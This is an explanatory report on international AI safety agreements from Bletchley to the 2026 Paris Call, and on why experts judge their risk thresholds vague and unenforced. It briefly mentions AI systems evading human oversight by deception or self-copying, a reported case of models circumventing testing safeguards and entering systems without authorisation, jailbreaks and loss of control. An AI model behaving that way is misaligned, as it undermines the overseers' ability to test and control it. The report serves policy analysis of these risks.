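# Why experts judge international AI safety agreements insufficient: enforcement, specificity and risk-based national policies

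## What the agreements promise and how far they bind

International AI safety agreements set out how governments, AI companies or both intend to prevent severe harm from the most capable AI systems. These harms include help with chemical or biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that evade human control. The series began in November 2023 with the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, and in the autumn of 2026 two groups of leaders issued declarations outside the summit series. None of these texts is a treaty. Many prominent researchers think them too weak for the danger, mainly because they contain few concrete limits, provide no way to punish a breach, and leave each country to write its own rules.

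*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it now, and none of the agreements defines the term by a fixed number, such as an amount of computation. A *treaty* is an agreement between states that is binding under international law, so a state that breaks it is legally responsible to the other parties. *Soft law* covers declarations, codes and statements of intent that guide conduct but are not legally binding. A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise, by a state or a company, that no court or authority can enforce as such. Companies cannot ordinarily join a treaty, so what OpenAI or Google promises at a summit is nearly always voluntary, at least until a legislature turns it into law. A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models.

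### The texts in order

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration at the summit of 1 and 2 November 2023, and New Zealand joined them in October 2024. Both China and the United States agreed to it, and only the New Delhi declaration of 2026 has since included both. Most of the text, published by the UK government as *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), is a shared description of a problem. The governments accepted that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and said that developers have a particularly strong responsibility for safety.

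The governments' own commitments at Bletchley were weaker, and no one there agreed to any limits. The governments resolved to build a common scientific understanding of the risks, support an international research network, and build "respective risk-based policies" at home, which leaves each government to decide its own rules. They also encouraged developers to be open, to whatever degree suited the context, about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities.

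The Seoul summit of 21 and 22 May 2024 produced three separate texts. Ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US) and the EU signed the leaders' statement, the Seoul Declaration. The Australian government's *Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the declaration and its annex. The leaders wanted their national frameworks to be interoperable, meaning different but able to work together. They also backed the new AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, and in the annex they stated a "shared ambition" to connect these institutes in an international network. The leaders did no more than "note" the promises that companies made at the same summit.

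Those company promises are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, and they are more demanding than anything the governments have signed. Sixteen companies originally signed them: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States; Cohere from Canada; Mistral AI from France; Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea; G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates; and Zhipu.ai from China. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined in February 2025, and the reference site Longterm Wiki puts the total at 20.

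Each company undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) (AGORA is an archive of AI policy documents), lays out what the framework has to do, roughly as follows:

1. Assess a model's risks across its life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
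2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduces it, and monitor how close the model is to them.
3. Explain which measures will keep the risk below the thresholds.
4. Lay down a procedure for a model that reaches a threshold. If no measure can bring the risk back down, the company will not develop or deploy the model at all.

The last step is the nearest thing to a red line in the series. But each company sets its own line, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government when the company considers that appropriate. The companies may also change their approach later if they explain the change publicly. They promised to report publicly on all of this, except for information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help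 judge whether a company is following its own framework, so a company could comply by saying that outsiders have no part in it.

Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed the third Seoul text, the Ministerial Statement of 22 May. They included Mexico and New Zealand, which had not signed at Bletchley. Brazil, China and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but did not sign this statement, although China sent representatives to the discussions. Ministers described two AI capabilities that could pose severe risks: meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, and the ability or tendency to escape human oversight, for instance through deception or by copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and academics to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described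 this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. The statement itself is more cautious, since the ministers had only "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. Computer Weekly's contemporary report, *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*, found that the statement "lacked specificity", and no later text in the series contains the shared thresholds.

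By the Paris summit in February 2025, the subject had widened beyond safety. Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* gives the closing text's title as "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence" and quotes its priorities, which are that AI should be open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy, as well as sustainable for people and the planet. Dawn's *UK, US refuse to sign AI declaration* (2025) reports 61 signatories, among them China, France, Germany and India. The US and Britain declined to sign for different reasons. The US vice president, JD Vance, used the summit to warn against excessive regulation, while the British government cited national security and "global governance", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Baroness Twycross (2025), a British minister, later explained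 in a letter to a fellow peer that the government agreed with much of the declaration but had not found enough practical clarity in it on global governance. The complaint about vagueness therefore comes from a government as well as from campaigners.

The New Delhi summit of February 2026 had the widest support but produced the least on severe risks. Eighty-eight countries and international organisations, including the US and China, adopted the New Delhi Declaration. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes a nonbinding agreement about access to AI, its use in health care and education, and ethical safeguards, with little operational detail. In the separate New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, companies promised to publish anonymised, aggregate data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in underrepresented languages and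 cultures. Both promises could be useful, but neither has much to do with catastrophic harm. In *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, called the company commitments a retreat from those made in Seoul and pointed out that the governments' declaration omits frontier AI altogether.

In September 2026, during the UN General Assembly season, the prime minister of Norway and the president and prime minister of Finland led a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. It followed what they described as AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards" and getting into real-world systems without authorisation. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 leaders at the launch on 21 September, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Four days later, Perspektif's Turkish-language report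 *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) counted 26 countries, still without the US and China.

The leaders called on companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by qualified outsiders with enough access to do the job. They wanted governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and urged UN members to "explore" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The leaders were mostly appealing to others to act, and they did not say who would make the testing mandatory.

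### The Paris Call of November 2026

The newest text is also the only one in the series that governments and companies have signed together. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted the meeting on 9 November 2026 that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Lists of signatories vary. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), from the day itself, has six countries and ten companies, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, gives the same numbers. The latest official list, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) of 10 November, has nine of each:

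- **Countries:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs.

According to a note on Canada's page, the statement was still open to endorsements. This explains the three extra countries, but not why Sakana AI, a Japanese company on the earlier list, no longer appears. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Stanciuc notes that the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

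The signatories made three sets of promises. First, policymakers, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. Second, all parties accept responsibility according to their role, including "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. Third, they will share information about serious incidents and early warning signs. This promise is worded more weakly, as the parties agreed to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Policymakers also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

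The most substantive clause for developers commits them to installing shutdown mechanisms that can stop a model's operations within their control, including during training and internal use. Covering training and internal use goes beyond most public discussion of AI safety, which concerns products already on sale. The clause on outside testing is much looser. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". This wording seems unlikely to force a company to change any current practice.

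The wording seems to have changed by one word during the day. In the Canadian version, the parties agree on the urgency of results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The host's own publication, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch version both add "verification" to that list, but the Dutch text contains no verification procedure.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

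The word "nonbinding" is too general for comparing these texts. *The Concept of Legalization* (Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane and colleagues, 2000), a standard work in international relations, proposed three separate measures of how far an agreement resembles law. *Obligation* is how far the parties have a legal duty to comply, so that others may judge their conduct by the rules and procedures of law. *Precision* is how unambiguously the rules define the conduct they require, permit or forbid. *Delegation* is how much authority the parties have given a third party to apply and interpret the rules, settle disputes and possibly make new rules.

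Each is a matter of degree, and an agreement can be high on one and low on another. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the ministers in Seoul cited, is high on all of them. It legally binds its members, lists specific chemicals, and has a standing organisation in The Hague that sends inspectors. Britain and Norway signed a text at the opposite end of the obligation scale three days after the Paris Call. The UK government's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expressly states that it creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law.

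The scheme was designed for agreements between states, so it fits company promises slightly less well. The ratings below are judgements based on the wording, and another reader might set a few of them one level higher or lower.

| Text | Signatories | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, Nov 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand later | Political only | Low | None |
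| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Political only | Low | None; a research network |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first | Political only, in strong terms | Moderate on procedure, low on limits | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Political only, a stated ambition | Low; two dangerous capabilities | None |
| Paris summit statement, Feb 2025 | 61, without the US and UK | Political only | Low | None |
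| New Delhi Declaration, Feb 2026 | 88 countries and organisations | Political only | Low | None |
| New Delhi company commitments, Feb 2026 | Indian and global AI companies | Political only | Moderate, on a narrow subject | None |
| Call for Control, Sept 2026 | 22 leaders at launch | An appeal | Low to moderate | None; a proposal to explore an institution |
| Paris Call, Nov 2026 | 9 countries, 9 companies (10 Nov list) | Political only, in strong terms | Moderate on shutdown, low elsewhere | Weak; existing national authorities |

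The entries in the obligation column hardly vary, though they differ in tone. A company that backs out of "commit not to develop or deploy" will be more embarrassed than a government that backs out of "resolve to work together", but the two phrases have about the same legal force.

The Seoul commitments stand out for their precision, but they are also most open to criticism on that point. A reader can check whether a company has published a framework, whether it includes thresholds, and whether it sets out what happens if they are crossed. According to a note in the text, it "should be possible to assess" whether a company has breached its thresholds. But the companies did not agree on where any threshold should lie, so two of them could comply fully and still accept very different levels of danger.

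The agreements delegate almost no authority. The Paris Call comes closest, with compliance "under the oversight" of national authorities and a mention of credible third-party evaluation. But those authorities set the standards, so where they have set none, a company has nothing to comply with. The Paris Call also names the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which works to make test methods and results easier to compare but has no power to tell a developer that its model has failed. The Call for Control contains the most ambitious idea, an institution that could enable verification, but the leaders behind it asked only that states explore the possibility.

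A low score does not by itself mean that an agreement has failed. In a companion article, *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued that states often have good reasons to prefer soft law: it is quicker to negotiate, requires them to give up less sovereignty, and lets them adjust while a problem is still poorly understood. These reasons all apply to AI. Negotiators who had set a precise technical limit in 2023 would probably have wanted to rewrite it by now. The argument is weaker for catastrophic risks, because states can learn from a mistake only if they survive it.

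### The critics and their case

The best early statement of the critics' position is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit opened. Its 25 authors included three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, as well as legal scholars and social scientists. They argued that society's response did not match how fast AI might advance, and that existing governance efforts lacked the institutions to prevent recklessness and hardly dealt with autonomous systems.

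Bengio and his co-authors proposed rules that automatically become strict when models reach certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. National regulators would need technical staff and the authority to act quickly. For the most dangerous systems, governments should be ready to license or halt development, and developers should have to show that their plans are safe before going ahead. Until such laws exist, the paper recommended "if-then" commitments, in which a company specifies in advance what it will do if its model has a particular dangerous ability. The Seoul commitments, made a day later, took much the same form. However, the paper called for commitments that were detailed and open to independent scrutiny, while the companies in Seoul kept control of most of the detail and most of the scrutiny.

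Critics' objections have changed little since then. They say that the agreements lack concrete limits, so it is often unclear what would count as a breach. Even where a breach would be clear, they say, nobody outside the company has the access to detect it or the power to punish it. Each government also bases its policy on its own view of the risk, which allows rules to diverge and gives developers a reason to favour countries with lenient ones. And the countries and companies that matter most can decline to join, as the US, China, Google and Meta did with the Paris Call. These objections are partly independent. A precise promise without enforcement would meet the first but not the second, and a strict law in one country would not bind the others.

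This criticism comes largely from AI researchers such as Bengio and Stuart Russell, and from non-profits that work on severe AI risks. Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, responded to the Paris Call by saying that it lacked teeth. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to agree on prohibitions, backed by enforcement, by the end of 2026. In a *Statement* on the September appeals at the UN, Anthony Aguirre (2026) of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, welcomed the leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but said that the urgency of the situation required practical solutions. Aguirre's colleague Mark Brakel, quoted by Nolan, said that participants in New Delhi had discussed risks from child safety to loss of control "in the corridors", but that these never reached the official outcome.

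The critics do not speak for every expert, and several of them see some value in voluntary texts. Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments in a UK government press release, particularly the promise to halt models that present extreme risks. His organisation LawZero endorsed the Paris Call, as did SaferAI, another safety group. Russell told Nolan it was a good sign that any commitments were made in New Delhi at all, and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. These critics see the texts as a first step, but worry that governments may treat them as enough.

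Others also disagree about what the agreements should lead to. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, rejected centralised oversight of AI in his New Delhi speech and offered countries American technology to build on instead. The British government of 2024 defended voluntary promises on their merits. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible department about mandatory rules for its article *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, the department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" and that the company commitments were "a historic first".

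## Why the risk thresholds are called too vague

Under the Seoul commitments, a company must stop work on a model that crosses a threshold if it cannot bring the risk back down. Critics say most companies word their thresholds too loosely for anyone to tell when a model has crossed one.

### Thresholds and the if-then chain

A *compute threshold* is a limit set by the number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For the models behind chatbots, a common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers can make this estimate before training starts, which is one reason lawmakers in the EU and California use FLOP figures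 to decide which developers have duties. But the figure only loosely indicates what a model can do, because better training methods produce the same ability from less computation.

A *capability threshold* is a limit based on what a model can do, such as help a novice make a weapon. Capabilities are much more closely tied to the actual danger, but they are much harder to measure.

Both kinds ought to rest on a *risk tolerance*, the greatest risk an actor will accept, stated as the probability and severity of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the safety group SaferAI, gives the example of a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. It helps to state the probability and severity as well as their product, because a 1% chance of losing $500 million and a one-in-100,000 chance of losing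 $500 billion both have an expected loss of $5 million, but few people would treat them as equal.

Stelling and colleagues describe how the parts should fit together. In this report's terms, the chain runs as follows:

1. The company states its risk tolerance.
2. It works out step by step how a model could cause harm, and sets a capability threshold at the point where existing protection would no longer keep the risk within the tolerance. It leaves a safety margin, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.
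3. It pairs that threshold with a *safeguard threshold*, the measurable level of protection required once a model has the capability.
4. It tests the model. If the model has crossed the capability threshold and the protection falls short of the safeguard threshold, the company pauses development or deployment until the protection is good enough.

Let *c* be the model's measured capability and *s* the measured strength of its safeguards. The company pauses whenever *c* ≥ *c*\* and *s* < *s*\*, where *c*\* and *s*\* are the thresholds. It has to choose these thresholds so that the yearly probability of harm above some size *H* stays below some number *p*. Without values for *H* and *p*, a company can still follow the rule, but an outsider cannot judge whether its thresholds are sensible.

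### "Meaningful" and "severe"

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the wording that companies use. Here is how five companies defined a threshold for help with biological or chemical weapons as of December 2025. Some definitions also cover radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Company | Who gets the help | How much help | Compared with what |
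|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds | "significantly help" | Not stated in the definition |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant background | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | "low to medium resourced actors" | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| Microsoft | People with, for example, a STEM education | "meaningful uplift" | Not stated in the definition |
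| Meta | Small groups of low or moderate skill | "uniquely enable" | Other available means, by implication |

*Uplift* is the increase in a person's ability to do something that comes from using the model. The five companies are fairly specific about who receives the uplift, but none gives a number for the amount. Suppose 8% of novices complete a laboratory task without a model and 12% complete it with one. That is a rise of half, or of four percentage points, and a company could defend calling it either meaningful or trivial. These definitions don't settle which it is, so the decision is left to the company that wants to release the model.

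According to METR, OpenAI judged that its research assistant, deep research, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, before it added safeguards. A reader cannot tell how far "on the cusp" is from the threshold, or which test result would have put the model over it.

"Severe" is no clearer, although two companies have put figures on the harm they mean. Stelling and colleagues report that OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, so the two economic figures differ by a factor of at least a hundred. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defines neither "heightened" nor "severe".

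METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve published frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. These counts give too favourable a picture because they include any company that states a condition, whether or not anyone could tell that it had been met.

### What became of the shared thresholds

Governments could have set some thresholds for all companies, and in Seoul 27 countries and the EU announced that they would try. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's digital secretary, said in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* that companies would set the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". Beth Barnes, METR's founder, called international agreement on such red lines vital.

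The ministers also listed factors an assessment might consider, including a model's capabilities and propensities, its safeguards, foreseeable misuse, and the setting in which people would use it. The factors are reasonable, but the ministers did not set a threshold for any of them. They left that for the Paris summit, less than nine months away.

The Paris summit did not deliver it. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes a shift from an exclusive focus on safety to "action", which meant adopting AI. People working on AI safety had expected the hosts to respect the process that began at Bletchley even if priorities changed, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI. Instead, the US vice president said he was not there to talk about AI safety, and several countries that had taken part since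 Bletchley declined to sign the closing statement.

Governments do not seem to have published any proposals for shared thresholds, in Paris or since. They never formally dropped the idea, but it seems to have lapsed. The Paris Call of November 2026 lists the earlier efforts it builds on. In the version published by the Government of the Netherlands, that list includes the companies' commitments from Seoul but not the ministers' statement from the same summit.

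RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* pointed to progress at the summit's side events and to promising early drafts of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The code, as METR quotes it, has signatories define risk tiers that "are measurable" and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. This is more specific than anything the ministers agreed in Seoul. But each company still defines its own tiers, so the code does not set how much danger a threshold should allow.

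### The Paris Call's clauses for developers

The Paris Call was the next chance to write down a common limit, but it does not contain the word "threshold". Its signatories promised a common evaluation framework, which might eventually include thresholds. The ministers in Seoul had made a similar promise about future work, but with a deadline, which the Paris Call lacks.

The developers' own commitments vary a lot in strength. They "commit to disclose model capabilities, limitations, and known risks" without qualification, but with no date or required level of detail. In the same sentence, they promise to support outside testing only "where appropriate" and in line with existing practices. The text does not specify who judges either condition, so presumably the developer does. A company that has never let outsiders test its models could even argue that continuing to refuse follows its existing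 practice.

The passage on incidents is weaker still. The parties only recognise the value of better reporting and of "exploring whether" some new form of cooperation is worthwhile, so it is hard to see how a signatory could break this commitment.

The shutdown clause is the exception, because an inspector with access could check whether a company has a mechanism to stop a model during training and internal use. However, the developers promised only to be able to stop a model and did not agree on any circumstances in which they would have to. In this respect, companies promised less under the Paris Call than in the 2024 Seoul commitments.

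This is the background to CeSIA's complaint that the Paris Call lacks teeth. Stanciuc, who reported the complaint, also pointed out that the signatories had not agreed on any shared risk limits. CeSIA had made a similar objection to the New Delhi Declaration, whose text is arranged in seven "chakras", or guiding pillars. It titled its newsletter *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("seven chakras and zero constraint for AI").

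CeSIA has also made a more definite proposal. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), published during the UN General Assembly in September, CeSIA and two other organisations urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their own successors. This request is narrower than one for "safe AI", and governments could set a numerical threshold for it, as OpenAI's framework already does. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI's threshold is a generational improvement in models in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. People could disagree about what counts as a generation, but this threshold is a far better starting point than the word "meaningful".

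### The SaferAI study

Governments have not set shared limits, so any precision has to come from the companies' own frameworks. The SaferAI study is the most detailed assessment of them. It scored each of the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a written justification for each of the 780 scores. A framework got 0% for omitting a subject and 25% for covering it partially with few details. An exemplary treatment would have got 100%. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider"). Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two more reviewed all of it for consistency.

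The criteria fall into four areas, which count equally towards the overall score.

| Company | Overall | Analysing and evaluating risks | Identifying risks | Governance | Treating risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 26% | 49% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 32% | 35% | 38% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 17% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 23% | 15% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 22% | 12% | 27% |
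| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 7% | 25% | 28% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 11% | 21% | 23% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 22% | 16% | 5% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 12% | 10% | 8% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 7% | 18% | 8% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 7% | 7% | 12% |
| Median | 18% | 17% | 16% | 20% | 21% |
| Best score on every criterion | 54% | 39% | 47% | 75% | 54% |

The last row shows an imaginary company that copies the best existing practice on each of the 65 criteria. It would score 54%, three times the median.

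No company reached 30% on analysing and evaluating risks, the area that includes thresholds. On risk tolerance, Meta scored highest with 22%, for describing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. None of the twelve companies expressed its tolerance as probability times severity. OpenAI, for instance, gives a figure for severe harm but does not say how likely such harm would have to be before the company found it unacceptable. No company explained how it had arrived at its tolerance.

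Eight companies scored 10% or less on putting numbers to their capability thresholds, and none scored above 10% on numerical safeguard thresholds for released models. As an example of a safeguard threshold, Stelling and colleagues suggest requiring that *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, succeed less than 1% of the time. No company justified in advance that its pairs of capability and safeguard thresholds would keep the remaining risk within its tolerance. For loss of control, which some researchers consider the gravest risk, the median score on concrete countermeasures was 6%, and companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

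Companies' pause policies are also weaker than the Seoul commitments would suggest. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored highest on these policies, at 50%. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at its critical thresholds but did not promise to withdraw a model already in use. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", which leaves unclear whether it will act and what would justify a risk. Company executives typically make the final decisions, and at OpenAI their authority explicitly includes "accepting residual risks".

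Several companies also tie their standards to what competitors do. Google DeepMind compares dangerous capabilities with those of "widely available" models. Meta's critical threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Anthropic's framework of May 2025 allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor had released similar capabilities without equivalent protection, on the grounds that the extra risk from Anthropic's own model would then be small.

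Each company's reasoning makes some sense taken alone, because a second copy of a dangerous tool adds less danger than the first. But if five companies all have such a clause and one drops its safeguards, each of the others can say that its own contribution is marginal. The public then ends up with five unprotected models, although only one company decided to take a large risk. Stelling and colleagues cite other researchers' concern that standards could fall collectively in this way. They also cite the reply of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's clause did require the company to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Both sides are describing a coordination problem, and the obvious way to deal with it would be for all the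 companies to share the same thresholds.

Two companies revised their frameworks while the study was under way, and both made some of their commitments weaker:

- xAI's version of February 2025 committed it to outside testing of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in some cases. By August it wrote only that it "may" do such things. The final version also dropped specific capability thresholds from the draft. In cyber evaluations, xAI's Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the levels in the draft.
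- Google DeepMind had defined one threshold for automated AI research as a substantial acceleration, for example a doubling, over the rates of 2020 to 2024. In the next version this became acceleration "from historical rates". The company also merged two cyber thresholds that had numerical benchmarks into one, and added a provision that lets it weigh marginal risk relative to competitors when deciding on a release.

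Neither company clearly justified its change, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had found the old wording mistaken or just wanted more leeway. Anthropic was more open about a larger change. In February 2026, too late to count in the scoring, it published a new version that dropped its earlier promise to pause unilaterally, and it explained its reasons at length.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' public documents, so a company that wrote well and did little would do better than one with good internal practice and terse public writing. They scored whether a commitment was present and detailed, so a clearly stated threshold could earn a good mark even if it was set recklessly high. The boundary between 25% and 50% is a matter of judgement, and a different focus can change the order substantially. Meta came out slightly ahead of Google DeepMind here, while AI Lab Watch, which rates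 companies' safety practices more broadly, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

The benchmark is also deliberately demanding, since it compares a young field with industries that have had decades to develop their methods, so I would not read much into the difference between 16% and 21%. The findings about what every framework lacks are more reliable because they are easy to check. Anyone who doubts them needs to find only one company that stated a probability.

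### Rewriting "meaningful uplift" as a rule

A testable version must specify who gets the help, what they are trying to do, what the comparison is, how large a difference counts, and what happens next. The following is one possible version, with illustrative numbers.

| Question | Answer in the rule |
|---|---|
| Who? | Adults with little or no laboratory experience |
| Which task? | Grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless stand-in virus within eight weeks, without human help |
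| What baseline? | Similar people, assigned at random, who have the ordinary internet but no AI model |
| What value? | The group with the model succeeds at least twice as often |
| What follows? | The company may not release the model until outside testers get past its safeguards in fewer than 1% of attempts; if it cannot achieve that, it stops developing the model |

A company might think doubling is too strict a threshold and a critic might think it far too lax, but they would be disagreeing about a number, and both would know afterwards whether the model had crossed it.

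Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment very close to this, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received goals and a stock list that included irrelevant materials, but no protocols. The three central tasks were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, which together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

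Only four people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five (6.6%) who had the internet alone, and the difference was not significant. The models seemed to help somewhat with individual tasks and steps. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, about six days sooner than the internet-only group, whose success rate was 55.3%. The difference in success rates was just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for cloning, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

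Whether these models crossed the threshold in the table depends on who has to prove it. On the full sequence of three tasks, the AI group was 0.79 times as likely to succeed, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models pass easily if a regulator has to prove that they doubled the success rate, but they fail if the company has to prove that they did not, because the data cannot rule out a ratio above two. The rule does not specify who has the burden of proof, so it needs this as a sixth element. Bengio and his co-authors would put the burden on the company, since they wanted developers to show that their plans are safe before going ahead.

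A larger trial would narrow the range but require much more laboratory work. By a standard calculation, detecting a doubling from 6.6% with 80% probability takes about 250 people in each group (for a one-sided test at the 5% level). That is more than three times the size of this trial, which had already scheduled nearly 24,000 hours of laboratory work. The results also appeared about six months after the last session, and the companies had released newer models by then.

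Hong and colleagues chose the internet of 2025 as their baseline, whereas OpenAI's framework uses the tools of 2021. A third option is the best AI model already available from another developer. Measured uplift would then shrink whenever a competitor released a better model, and a model could give a novice enormous help yet count as providing no uplift.

### Whether companies could do better now

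The companies' best defence is that the science is too young for fixed numerical thresholds. Microsoft makes a version of this argument in a passage of its framework quoted by METR, saying that qualitative thresholds "offer important flexibility across different models and contexts" while understanding is still developing. The novice trial supports the argument, because even a careful and expensive study left a wide range of possible answers about models that were soon out of date. A number written into an agreement in 2024 might by now be very easy to exceed, or measure something that no longer matters.

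The 54% figure is a partial answer. Companies have already published every practice it counts, so most could write much stronger frameworks without waiting for new research. But the figure is weaker evidence about thresholds than it seems, because much of the room for improvement is in governance, where the best existing practices add up to 75% and the median is 20%. Companies can borrow risk officers and audits from banking. In analysing and evaluating risks, copying every best practice would get a company to only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies may have failed to adopt mature governance methods, whereas some of the methods needed for risk analysis may not exist yet. They also caution that a practice that works at one company may not work at another, and that a company behind the frontier can promise more because it is less likely to have to keep its promises.

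I think the defence is persuasive for capability thresholds in biology, where a good measurement takes months and hundreds of people. It is weaker for automated research, since Google DeepMind had a figure and removed it, and OpenAI still had one when the study was done. It is also weaker for safeguards, because testers can already count how many attacks succeed, even if they disagree about which attacks to try.

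Estimating the probability that a model will cause a disaster is very difficult, but a company can set its risk tolerance without measuring the model, because it only has to decide what probability would be unacceptable. It could publish that number now, admit that it cannot yet show the model's risk is below it, and revise the number later with reasons.

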